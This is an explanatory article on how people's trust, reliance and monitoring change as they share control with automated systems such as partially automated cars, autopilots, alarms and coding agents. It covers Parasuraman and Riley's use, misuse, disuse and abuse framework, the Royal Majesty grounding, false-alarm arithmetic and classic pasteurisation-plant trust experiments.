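# How trust, fear and behaviour change over time when people share control with machines

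## Sharing control with a machine and measuring change over time

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that do part of a task for them, such as steering a car, flying an aircraft or writing software. Much of the research concerns how people change as they use a machine repeatedly. They may come to trust it more or less, check it less often, become less nervous, or get out of practice at the work it has taken over. These changes matter for safety because many of these machines still need a person to notice their mistakes.

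A car with partial driving automation is a simple example. The car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On the first day, a new owner might keep both hands close to the wheel and follow every bend. A month later, the same person may be glancing at a phone on the motorway. This could be because the driver trusts the car more, has learned how long the warning chime takes to sound, or is bored. A software update could also have made the car steer better. Telling these explanations apart requires careful definitions first, and then careful study design.

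### Shared, traded and supervisory control

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank wrote that a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times (recounted in de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, 2022).

A steering wheel that pushes back is an example of shared control. A motor applies a gentle force towards the centre of the lane while the driver holds the wheel, so the wheel's angle depends on both. Engineers call this haptic shared control, and some cars already have a basic version of it as lane-keeping assistance. A warning light does not count, because the driver still decides and acts alone. The computer that keeps an unstable military jet in the air does not count either, because the pilot could not do that part of the job without it. De Winter and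 colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for almost any arrangement in which the automation is imperfect and a human still matters.

An autopilot handover is an example of traded control. The pilot switches on the autopilot, which flies the aircraft until the pilot disconnects it and flies by hand. The machine can also start the trade, as when a car's emergency braking cuts in without waiting for the driver. One vehicle can combine shared and traded control. If a car has a steering wheel that pushes back and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, the driver shares control of the steering with the machine and trades control of the speed.

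In supervisory control, the machine does the task while the person watches and steps in when needed. Coding agents, which use an AI model to edit files and run commands, are a recent example. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the Manual mode of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user has to judge each request, even if they write no code. Supervisory control overlaps with traded control, which is defined by who has the task at a given time. For example, a driver who has handed over the steering supervises the car until taking it back.

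SAE International, a standards body, sorts car automation into numbered levels, two of which come up often in this research. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system also monitors the surroundings, and the driver must take over when prompted. A long look at a phone is therefore a lapse at Level 2 but may be acceptable at Level 3, so applying results from one level to the other needs justification.

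"Shared autonomy" can cover all three arrangements, but its meaning varies between fields. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robotics paper, applies the term to any framework that distributes control authority between an operator and an autonomous system. In assistive robotics, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats "shared autonomy" and "shared control" as the same thing. The user gives coarse guidance, such as nudging a robot arm towards a cup, and the robot works out the fine movements of the grasp. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) splits this goal-predictive assistance into two steps. The system first estimates what the user is trying to do, then mixes the user's command with its own. A lane-keeping steering wheel doesn't need to guess which of several goals the driver has. A robotics finding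 about "shared control" may therefore concern how people react to a machine that guesses their intentions, rather than to one that pushes on the steering wheel.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard account of trust in this field comes from a 2004 review by Lee and See. *Trust in automation* defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or not checking its work.

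Lee and See link trust to behaviour through a chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine feed trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore does not always lead to use. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. A pilot who thinks the autopilot is good may still leave it off if they think they fly better.

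Calibration is the match between trust and what the machine can do. In overtrust, trust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and in distrust it falls short of them. Overtrust can lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, terms from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 framework of use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Lee and See add two more properties, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes, so a driver who trusts a car equally on a clear motorway and in heavy rain has poor resolution if the car performs much worse in rain. Functional specificity is how far trust is tied to particular functions, such as the cruise control but not the lane centring. A trust score alone cannot measure any of these. For example, a rise from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale improves calibration if the machine's capability warrants a 4, but worsens it if the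 capability warrants a 2.

Trust and reliance are different things, so a driver's questionnaire score and glances can change in opposite directions, or one can change while the other stays the same. In the first study in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 22 people each drove a simulated city commute five times with a Level 2 system that worked almost without fault until a staged failure near the end of the last drive. Trust, measured just before each drive, was clearly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first, but the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road stayed at around 20 percent throughout.

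One likely reason is that the car warned drivers when they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds within a 30-second window. Drivers could trust the system more and still watch the road to avoid the warning. The steady total may also have hidden changes in where drivers looked and for how long. They looked at the instrument panel less in the fourth drive than in the first, and single glances away from the road seemed to get longer over the first four drives, though Nkusi and colleagues did not test the glance lengths statistically. The time the system was switched on is also a poor measure of reliance in this experiment, because drivers were told to keep it on as much as possible.

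Surveys have the opposite weakness, because they depend on drivers noticing their own behaviour. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, owners of Level 2 cars reported high trust and said they monitored the car most of the time. Only 1 percent said they rarely watched the road, and another 1 percent said they slept. These answers may well be accurate, but a driver who has stopped noticing how often they look away will give the same answer as one who never looks away, and only a camera can tell the two apart.

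### Minutes, days and years

People who use automation change over at least three time scales. Within minutes, in a single session, their attention can drift and a visible fault can lower their trust. Repeated sessions over days can show what carries over from one session to the next, including what people learn about the machine's quirks. It takes months or years of use to show whether a habit lasts or a manual skill has faded.

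The simulator data from Nkusi and colleagues show why these scales need separate treatment. Average trust rose slightly during most drives and slipped back during the one or two days between them, and both movements became smaller as the study went on. A single-session experiment would have caught the rise and missed the slip. The moment of asking mattered too. Trust scores from before the drives changed significantly across the five sessions, while scores from after the drives did not, so a researcher who handed out the questionnaire only at the end of each drive could have concluded that nothing much had happened. (The failure in the last drive pulled down that drive's closing score, which accounts for some of the contrast.)

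Rhim, Kwak and colleagues (2023) argue in *The dynamic nature of trust* that most experiments on trust in robots use a single session, which treats trust as fixed and cannot show it growing or decaying. Assuming that such results hold over longer periods is risky because early effects may be unusually large. *Long-term effects of advanced driver assistance systems* (Larsson and Varhelyi, 2012) reviewed the evidence and found some indications that effects are greatest at the start of a study and later settle at a lower level.

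Novelty is one possible cause. People often take more interest in a technology, and perform better with it, because it is new. *Systemizing Long-Term Research* (Mbelekani and Bengler, 2023) cites an estimate that this novelty effect takes at least two months to become minimal. The estimate comes from research on learning with new technology and may not apply to cars. If it is roughly right for them, a four-week trial with a borrowed car ends before the novelty wears off.

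How long a study has to run before it counts as "long-term" is a question without an agreed answer. Mbelekani and Bengler collect some of the candidates. Studies of adaptive cruise control that called themselves longitudinal lasted between two weeks and two months. One author sets the threshold at six months. Martens and Jenssen, in 2012, proposed five phases of adaptation to driver assistance:

- first encounter, lasting 1 to 6 hours
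- learning, 3 to 4 weeks
- trust, 1 to 6 months
- adjustment, 6 to 12 months
- readjustment, 1 to 2 years

On that scheme, the five simulator drives, which took each participant between 9 and 13 days, cover the first encounter and part of the learning phase. A month-long field trial ends at about the start of the trust phase. One problem with the scheme, which Mbelekani and Bengler take from work by Metz and colleagues, is that the durations partly reflect how long people had an equipped car rather than how long they used the system. After a month of workdays, someone who commutes for an hour a day with the automation on will have about 20 hours of experience, while a neighbour with the same car who tried the system twice will have perhaps 20 minutes.

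Other researchers measure change by the number of encounters instead of elapsed time. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) compares people's first response to an autonomous car with their last after repeated interactions, and describes the result as a long-term effect. This comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the same people would respond a year later.

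*Long-term is no term*, a 2025 systematic review by Nkusi, Grabbe and Bengler, examines how research on drivers and vehicles uses the expression "long-term". According to an author's summary on the Technical University of Munich's website, the use is sometimes misleading. The review also traces how drivers learn and adapt through repeated exposure to automated driving, and proposes a conceptual model of driver adaptation. Readers of this literature are therefore better off ignoring the label and looking for the number of sessions, the hours of active use and the calendar time.

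### Following the same people, or comparing different ones

A within-person study measures the same people repeatedly and compares each person's results over time. A cross-sectional study measures different people once and compares, say, experienced users with beginners. Cross-sectional work is much cheaper and can reach people with years of experience, but it cannot show that anyone changed. The survey in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust* found that Level 2 users with higher mileage trusted their cars more. Time on the road may build trust, but it may also be that people who trust their cars choose to drive further, or that high-mileage drivers use roads that suit the system.

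Surveys of current users also miss everyone who has stopped using the system. Suppose ten people buy such a car, five with a trust score of 2 and five with a score of 4, for an average of 3. Within a year, the five with the lower score stop using the system. A survey of the remaining users would then show an average of 4, even though nobody's trust had changed.

The second study by Nkusi and colleagues shows a related weakness in comparing groups. They invited 25 new participants, whose car repeatedly announced that it could not continue and handed back control, and compared the 23 who remained in the analysis with the 22 from the first study. Trust was lower in the new group, but it was already significantly lower just before the first drive, when nobody had yet experienced one of these handovers on the test route. The handovers therefore cannot fully explain the later gap between the groups.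 Measuring changes within each group from drive to drive avoids this particular problem.

Within-person studies also lose participants. For the first simulator study, the researchers invited 30 people and analysed 22, after three missed an appointment and technical problems spoiled the data of five. In the second, they dropped two of 25, one for technical reasons and one because of nausea. A broken eye tracker probably has nothing to do with trust, but missed appointments and nausea are harder to dismiss. People who dislike the experience may be the most likely to leave, which would raise average trust among those who stay. This risk grows with the length of the study, so it is greater in month-long and year-long studies than in one that takes less than two weeks and pays participants €75 at the last session.

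Longer studies also have the problem that the machine changes. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 drivers, all new to partial automation, who each had a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla updates its cars over the air, and the paper lists twelve software versions that ran on the study vehicles, from 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3. It does not examine how the updates affected behaviour. Drivers may therefore have adapted to somewhat different systems, and a driver's habits may have shifted because the software changed. Driver monitoring has changed too. During the study, the car measured attention by force on the steering wheel and did not use its driver-facing camera for this, so the results describe a form of supervision that a newer car may not have.

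A single update to a software agent can change the user's role. Earlier versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode. From version 2.1.228 on Mac and Linux, terminal sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans start by default in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. A researcher counting how many actions a subscriber approved by hand each week could see the number drop sharply on the day of the update, even if the subscriber's trust in the agent had not changed.

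## Parasuraman and Riley's framework of use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman, of the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley, of the Honeywell Technology Center, published a review called *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*. Researchers still use its four terms to classify the ways people and automated machines work together, well or badly. By automation, Parasuraman and Riley meant a machine, usually a computer, doing something that a person used to do. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) defines it similarly, so what counts as automation changes over time. An electric starter motor counted as automation when drivers still cranked engines by hand, but is now considered an ordinary part of the car.

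### The four terms

"Use" is a neutral term for an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. A pilot makes this decision when choosing whether to leave the autopilot connected or disconnect it and land by hand.

"Misuse" is overreliance on automation, in which the operator fails to monitor the machine properly or lets its output bias a decision. "Disuse" is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when a control-room operator mutes a useful alarm and leaves it muted. "Abuse" occurs when designers automate a function, and managers put it into service, without due regard for how it will affect operators' performance. Operators are then left with whatever tasks the designers did not automate.

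The framework uses "misuse" and "abuse" differently from everyday English. A ship's officer who operates an autopilot as intended can still misuse it by trusting it for too long, whereas misusing a device usually means breaking its rules, such as by sitting in the back seat of a car that is steering itself. Abuse refers to harm to the operators' work, not damage to the machine.

### Why use is hard to predict

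Parasuraman and Riley say that trust, mental workload and risk influence whether people use automation. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an anonymous online summary that follows the paper page by page, also lists self-confidence and "cognitive overhead", the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid.

Operators say they turn to automation when they are busy, but when experimenters made a task harder, people often used the automation no more than before. One reason could be overhead, the extra work needed to use the automation. A pilot who has to reprogram a flight computer shortly before landing must do that work when they can least spare the effort. Self-confidence also matters, as Lee and See describe. People tend to hand over a task when they trust the machine more than their own skill. Risk could increase or reduce their use of automation, depending on whether they are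 more afraid of their own mistakes or the machine's.

General attitudes to automation are also a poor guide to how much people rely on it. According to the same summary, the paper cites two studies that found no relationship.

Parasuraman and Riley warn that these factors interact and that individuals differ widely, which makes use difficult to predict. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that in Lee and Moray's experiments with a simulated juice-pasteurisation plant, some participants favoured manual control, others favoured automation, and few switched during a session, even after a fault. An average can hide such a split. If half of a group always uses the automation and the other half never does, average use is 50 percent, although nobody in the group uses it half the time.

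### Misuse: the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

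In a letter about the accident, the NTSB (1997) traced the error to the GPS antenna cable. About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable connection had separated enough for the receiver to switch to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect this change, so it kept steering by the estimate and no longer corrected for wind, current or sea. For more than a day, wind and waves from the east-northeast pushed the ship steadily towards the west-southwest while the autopilot registered it as on course.

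The officers had other information. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* recounts that a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and that the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. After the ship lurched, the master returned to the bridge. The crew increased the scale of the radar and saw the coast of Nantucket about 10 miles to the northwest. A plot from Loran-C, a radio navigation system that does not depend on GPS, confirmed their position. Either check could have exposed the error much earlier.

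The case fits the factors that Parasuraman and Riley give for poor monitoring, which are workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how clearly it displays its state. Consistency and display matter most here. The autopilot steered the same way before and after the cable came apart, so its behaviour gave the officers little reason to look again. *Flight to the Future* describes the general problem using the researchers Sarter and Woods's phrase "strong but silent", for machines that can carry out long sequences of actions with little input while giving the operator little indication of what they are doing. In laboratory studies, people have watched a machine of steady reliability less closely than one whose reliability kept changing.

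### Disuse: paper mills and false alarms

In 1988, Shoshana Zuboff described paper mills where some operators rejected the new automated controllers, so the mills lost some of the automation's potential benefit. This is a clear case of disuse, because the controllers were available and these operators chose not to use them.

Parasuraman and Riley identify alarms that sound falsely as a common cause of disuse. The problem often starts with arithmetic that designers overlook. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. An alarm detects 99 percent of faults, and also sounds on 5 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there will be:

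- 100 faults, of which the alarm catches 99
- 99,900 checks without a fault, of which 4,995 set off the alarm anyway

The alarm sounds 5,094 times, and 99 of those alarms are true. As a formula, the share of alarms that are true is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 percent. An operator who works through 1,000 checks a month would hear about 51 alarms, of which one, on average, would be real.

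Few of the alarms are true because the fault has a low base rate, meaning that it is rare. If the same alarm monitored an older machine with a fault in 1 of every 100 checks, about 17 percent of its alarms would be true. On the original machine, an alarm that caught every fault would add only one true alarm to the 99. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would make about half the alarms true.

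Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but the alarm will then miss more faults. They often prefer a low threshold because a missed engine fire is much worse than a false warning. This reasoning makes sense for the alarm alone, but a person's response also depends on how reliable earlier alarms were. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an analysis by Sorkin and Woods in which the threshold that gave the best performance for an automated aid alone did not give the best performance for the aid and the person together.

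Researchers call the result the "cry wolf" effect. People who have heard many false alarms respond more slowly, ignore the alarm or disable it. Operators who answer an alarm promptly in the first week may ignore it after several months, even though the device has not changed. Dzindolet and colleagues report that Bliss and colleagues reduced the effect in 1995 by telling people how trustworthy the alarm was. This remedy requires a trustworthy alarm, and the one in the example is wrong 98 percent of the time it sounds.

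#### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

An alarm gives information when it is silent, too. In work from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished between complying with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, and relying on it, which means getting on with other work while it is quiet. (Reliance in this sense is narrower than reliance on a machine in general.)

In the example, the alarm stays silent on 94,906 of the 100,000 checks, and there is a fault in only one of those. Silence is therefore very strong evidence that there is no fault, while the alarm sounding is weak evidence that there is one. An operator could sensibly rely on the silence and still be reluctant to comply with the alarm when it sounds. Asking only how much the operator trusts the alarm would not distinguish these two responses.

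False alarms give people a reason to stop complying with a warning system, and missed faults give them a reason to stop relying on its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. A designer who lowers the alarm threshold to reduce misses makes that silence more reliable, but also causes more false alarms.

Alarms can help by showing how likely the danger is. Bustamante and Bliss tested such "likelihood alarms" on people who were busy with several other tasks. Participants responded to these alarms less often overall than to ordinary ones, but they responded less often to false alarms and more often to true ones. The benefit was especially noticeable when workload was high. Counting only total responses would have made the likelihood alarms look worse.

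### How abuse leads to misuse and disuse

In the alarm example, a designer's decision leads to an operator's habit. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

Suppose a chemical plant installs an automatic controller and a new alarm. The controller almost never fails, and management reassigns the operators from running the process to watching it. After months without a fault, they check the controller less and less. The alarm goes off several times a shift for no reason, so they learn to silence it. They now misuse the controller and disuse the alarm, and both habits grew out of decisions made before they began working with either device.

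Abuse can also cause harm without any change in the operators' habits. The online summary of the 1997 paper describes an aircraft sensor that detects weight on the wheels. Designers can use it to lock certain controls until the aircraft has landed, to prevent pilot error. But if the sensor fails after touchdown, the lock stops the pilot from using the controls when they are needed. Managers' rules can cause similar harm. In another of the paper's cases, a transit operator's policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to a train collision.

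These accidents support the claim that decisions by designers and managers can contribute to a later failure. They are weaker evidence that operators' checking declines over months. Showing this would require measuring the same people repeatedly, and an accident investigation usually begins after the habit has formed.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) offers a rule against abuse. It recommends choosing what to automate based on what would compensate for human weaknesses and exploit human strengths, not on what technology is available. The first weakness it lists for air traffic controllers is difficulty noticing rare, unexpected events, which is the job people are left with when a reliable machine does everything else. The council also recommends introducing new tools gradually and closely monitoring them in operation, which would give managers a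 chance to see habits changing before an accident.

### What counts as correct use?

Judging whether an operator relies on a machine too much or too little requires a standard for the right amount. Dzindolet and colleagues use the standard of a rational person, who relies on an automated aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and otherwise ignores it. Disuse is failing to rely on the aid when a rational person would, and misuse is relying on it when a rational person would not.

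By this standard, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed to compare the autopilot's position with another source. They didn't need to steer by hand, and the autopilot may well have steered better than they would have. If each check costs $5 of an officer's time and a grounding costs $7 million, checking is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than one grounding in 1.4 million checks. The $5 is made up, and the $7 million leaves out the danger to the people aboard, but the conclusion would hold even if either number were very different.

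It is harder to say whether ignoring alarms is disuse. In the earlier example, an operator has to answer about 51 alarms to find one real fault, so answering every alarm is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than about 51 times as bad as answering an alarm. Missing an engine fire is clearly that bad, but an operator who ignores a printer's low-toner alarm is behaving sensibly, and "disuse" is the wrong word. In the paper-mill case, rejecting the controllers was likewise disuse only where they would have outperformed the operators by enough to justify the effort of learning to use them.

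#### Measuring misuse in the laboratory

The standard is harder to apply in an experiment than it looks. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a study in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. About half did. Before answering, the students saw the verdict of a computer aid, which they knew was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on their group. The researchers measured misuse as the probability that a student erred when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the probability that a student erred when the aid was right. Misuse was 0.27 and disuse was 0.13, so they concluded that misuse was more common, whatever the aid's reliability.

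This measure conflicts with the definition based on gains and losses. A student who can spot the soldier 75 percent of the time, and has an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, would do better to copy the aid on every slide than to ignore it. But the student would then err every time the aid erred and never when it was right, which would count as the greatest possible misuse under this measure.

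The published figures may even point the other way for the best aid. If 0.27 and 0.13 held in the 90-percent group, those students erred on about 14 percent of slides, when copying the aid would have limited their errors to 10 percent. By the standard of gains and losses, they relied on it too little. (This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers calculated error rates with a method from signal detection theory instead of simply counting mistakes.)

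A second set of experiments is a fairer test. Students judged the slides before seeing the aid's answers. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count in ten randomly selected trials, and they earned a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81 percent chose their own answers. This was clearly disuse if the aim was to win coupons.

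Little money was at stake, though. If a student made 40 errors in 200 trials and the aid made 20, choosing the aid would raise the expected winnings from $4.00 to $4.50. Some students also had other aims. Of those with a computer aid, 17 percent mentioned a moral obligation to rely on themselves, as did 44 percent of those whose aid was another person's answers. One wrote that basing the coupons on their own performance seemed more "fair". A student who gives up 50 cents to feel they earned the reward is not obviously making a mistake. The standard therefore also needs to specify whose gains count, and at work the employer, the operator and the public may disagree about that.

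### Do the labels explain anything?

The four terms classify behaviour, so calling the grounding "misuse" doesn't explain why the officers failed to check. The explanation has to come from the factors attached to the terms, such as false alarms or a poor display. These factors give the framework some practical use. If false alarms cause disuse, for example, reducing them should make people respond to alarms more often, which an experiment can test.

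Dzindolet and colleagues try to go further with three kinds of causes:

- **Cognitive:** people accept the machine's answer to save the effort of working out their own, which is one form of automation bias.
- **Social:** people compare how reliable they think the machine is with how reliable they think they are, and either estimate may be wrong.
- **Motivational:** people make less effort when they think the machine can manage without them, as some members of a group do when others seem to have the work in hand.

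*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds the simpler possibility that operators do not realise they can choose between automatic and manual control.

The soldier experiments give the cognitive explanation some support. Misuse seemed to dominate when the aid answered first, and disuse when students committed to an answer before seeing the aid's. However, the two sets of experiments also measured different things. In the first, students could use the aid's answer on each slide, while in the second they made a single choice about whose answers would earn coupons, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

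Designers cannot use the motivational explanation to predict whether higher stakes will increase or decrease disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that higher rewards and penalties make people try harder themselves, so they rely less on automation and may disuse it. They suggest that this is why some Gulf War soldiers reported turning off their automated systems. Yet when they discuss the coupon experiments, they predict that higher rewards or penalties would have decreased disuse. Both outcomes are plausible, since someone with more to lose might concentrate harder on the task or think harder about whether they or the machine would do it better.

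### Does "misuse" blame the operator?

The word "misuse" suggests that the operator did something wrong. Seven years before the framework appeared, Donald Norman (1990) argued in *The "problem" of automation* that the trouble with automation lay in poor feedback and interaction. He wrote that designers should assume that people will make errors, and that machines should give them continual feedback. From this point of view, the equipment on the *Royal Majesty* informed the officers badly, and calling their behaviour misuse wrongly puts the emphasis on them.

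In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise the field for tending to regard people as components of a work system. A component either performs to specification or fails. Applied to the four terms, this criticism would be that "misuse" and "disuse" treat a person's reasonable response to a confusing machine as the failure of a component.

By including abuse as the fourth term, Parasuraman and Riley make designers and managers responsible for some of the misuse and disuse that follows. The online summary also reports their view that automation moves human error from the operator to the designer without eliminating it. In *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation*, Riley similarly wrote that the ways operator, system and environment can interact to produce errors may not be obvious to designers, and that those who design and certify flight decks should know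 what leads pilots to rely on automation too much or too little.

This answers much of the objection, provided that people use all four terms. They can easily blame only the operator, whose mistake comes last and is the most visible. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew entered part of the code for a nearby navigational beacon and chose the first option that the flight computer listed, which was a beacon in Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. By their account, the aircraft began to turn towards it and soon afterwards hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Accepting the computer's first suggestion without checking it was misuse. But someone had also designed a system with very similar codes and a list that put the wrong beacon first, where a crew in the habit of choosing the top entry would select it.

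In another letter, the NTSB (1997) listed among the factors contributing to the *Royal Majesty* accident inadequate international standards for training officers and for designing, installing and testing integrated bridge systems. Retraining the officers might have led them to compare the GPS with Loran-C more often, but it would not have enabled the autopilot to detect that the GPS had switched to dead reckoning.

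## How trust rises, falls and settles with experience

Trust is one of the factors that Parasuraman and Riley use to explain why people switch a machine on or leave it off. It changes as people see how well the machine works. Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated milk plant. Muir and Moray, and after them Lee and Moray, had volunteers run the plant on a computer, made its pumps go wrong, and asked how much the volunteers trusted them. (Lee and Moray published first, in 1992, and Muir and Moray in 1996.)

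### The pasteurisation plant

The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve then sorts the milk by temperature. In the version that Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, milk between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, while cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator can type commands to set the pump rate or leave it to an automatic controller, and can switch at any time.

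*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, in which participants controlled a plant with two pumps and a heater, each with manual and automatic settings. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell substantially after each fault.

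Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial using trust on the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. In simplified form:

trust now = a × previous trust + b × output − c × fault

Here "fault" is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 if not, and a, b and c are estimated from the ratings. The value of a determines how long a fault affects trust. Suppose that a is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points (both numbers are made up). If everything else stays the same, trust will be 1.6 points below its usual level one trial later, 1.28 points below after two trials and about 1 point below after three.

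This matches the pattern Lee and See describe, in which a fault has its largest effect immediately and a smaller effect that fades over time. According to their review, trust falls and then recovers after a temporary fault, but after a permanent one it keeps falling until the operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

Trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's experiment, possibly because operators who switch to manual control can no longer see how well the automatic controller would have done. An operator who never turns on a repaired pump has no chance to regain trust in it. Some other kinds of automation don't have this problem. For example, a system that highlights possible targets on a screen stays visible to people who ignore its suggestions, so they can notice when it improves.

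A similar equation from Lee and Moray's 1994 work accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation. Some of this good fit probably reflects inertia. If people tend to keep the setting they used last time, their past behaviour will predict their next choice well, whatever they think of the pump.

#### Small faults that people cannot predict

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray varied the type of fault. The pump could respond exactly as requested, always run too fast, or miss its target by a random amount, and the display of the pump rate could be wrong in the same ways. They reported that any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even when the incompetence had no effect on the plant's overall performance. With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience.

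Lee and See add that a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant error. This makes sense because an operator can correct for a constant error in advance, but not for a random one, even if it is small. If the pump always runs 10 percent too fast, an operator who wants 50 litres a second can ask for about 45.5.

Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. They could then be slower to correct their trust, because people who rarely look at a machine miss some of its mistakes.

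### What trust is based on

Lee and See group the information behind trust into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as the designers intended. A driver might trust adaptive cruise control because it has kept a safe distance all week (performance), because they understand how it measures the gap (process), or because they read in the manual that it is meant for motorways (purpose).

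Trust is easier to lose when it has only one of these bases. If a driver trusts the cruise control only because of its perfect record, that reason is gone once the system brakes late. A driver who also knows that the sensor works badly in heavy spray can attribute the late braking to wet roads and keep trusting the system in dry weather.

That second driver's trust has high specificity, meaning that it is tied to particular functions or conditions. There was some evidence of this in the milk plant, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to another within the same component.

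The design of a system's voices can affect whether a change in trust in one component spreads to the others. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, reports an experiment with simulated smart homes that had several components. When all the components spoke with the same voice and one became less reliable, trust changed for all of them. When there were four voices, trust fell only for the component that was getting worse. The number of voices affected trust but not how people used the system.

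Specificity also applies to time. Trust with high temporal specificity changes from moment to moment as the machine's capability changes, while trust with low temporal specificity responds only to long-term changes. Resolution also varies between people. Lee and See report that some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability, but other people's changed relatively little.

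### Does trust begin with faith?

Muir based her theory of how trust develops on research into close relationships by Rempel and colleagues. They argued that people first trust a partner because they can predict what the partner will do. Later they come to see the partner as dependable, and finally they have faith that the partner will be caring in situations that have not arisen yet. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order.

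Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with ratings of faith best predicting overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. In Lee and See's explanation, the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they had seen much of its work, so at first they had little except its purpose to go on. On this view, trust develops in no fixed order and depends on the information available.

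Jieun Lee's replication found neither order. She recruited 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba and trained them for at least eight sessions, until they scored over 80 percent. Three later crashed the plant by letting the vat run empty, so she analysed only the other nine. The table shows the percentage of the variance in overall trust that each rating accounted for on its own.

| When participants gave the rating | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
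|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42 | 90 | 45 |
| After the first training session | 83 | 92 | 69 |
| After the last training session | 42 | 86 | 26 |
| After the fault-free experimental session | 69 | 90 | 52 |

Dependability was the best predictor every time. It was also the best predictor at most points in a later experiment with engineering students.

These results give good reason to doubt that trust in machines usually starts with faith, but they are weaker evidence that it starts with dependability. The questionnaire measured dependability by asking how much participants could "count on the pump to do its job", and overall trust by asking how much they trusted the pump. Those questions are nearly the same, so the answers should agree closely at any stage. Ratings of dependability and predictability also overlapped so much at two of the four points that the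 analysis could not cleanly separate them.

The participants also left the pump on automatic for longer, about 64 percent of the time compared with about 12 percent in Muir and Moray's experiment. Lee suggests that people had become more used to automation in the intervening decades. Alternatively, her participants may have found manual control too difficult. Some of them could not identify the pump errors at all, which may be why random pump errors did not lower their trust. With an honest display, average trust was 84.9 out of 100 when the pump made random errors and 83.8 when it made none.

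### How much one success or failure matters

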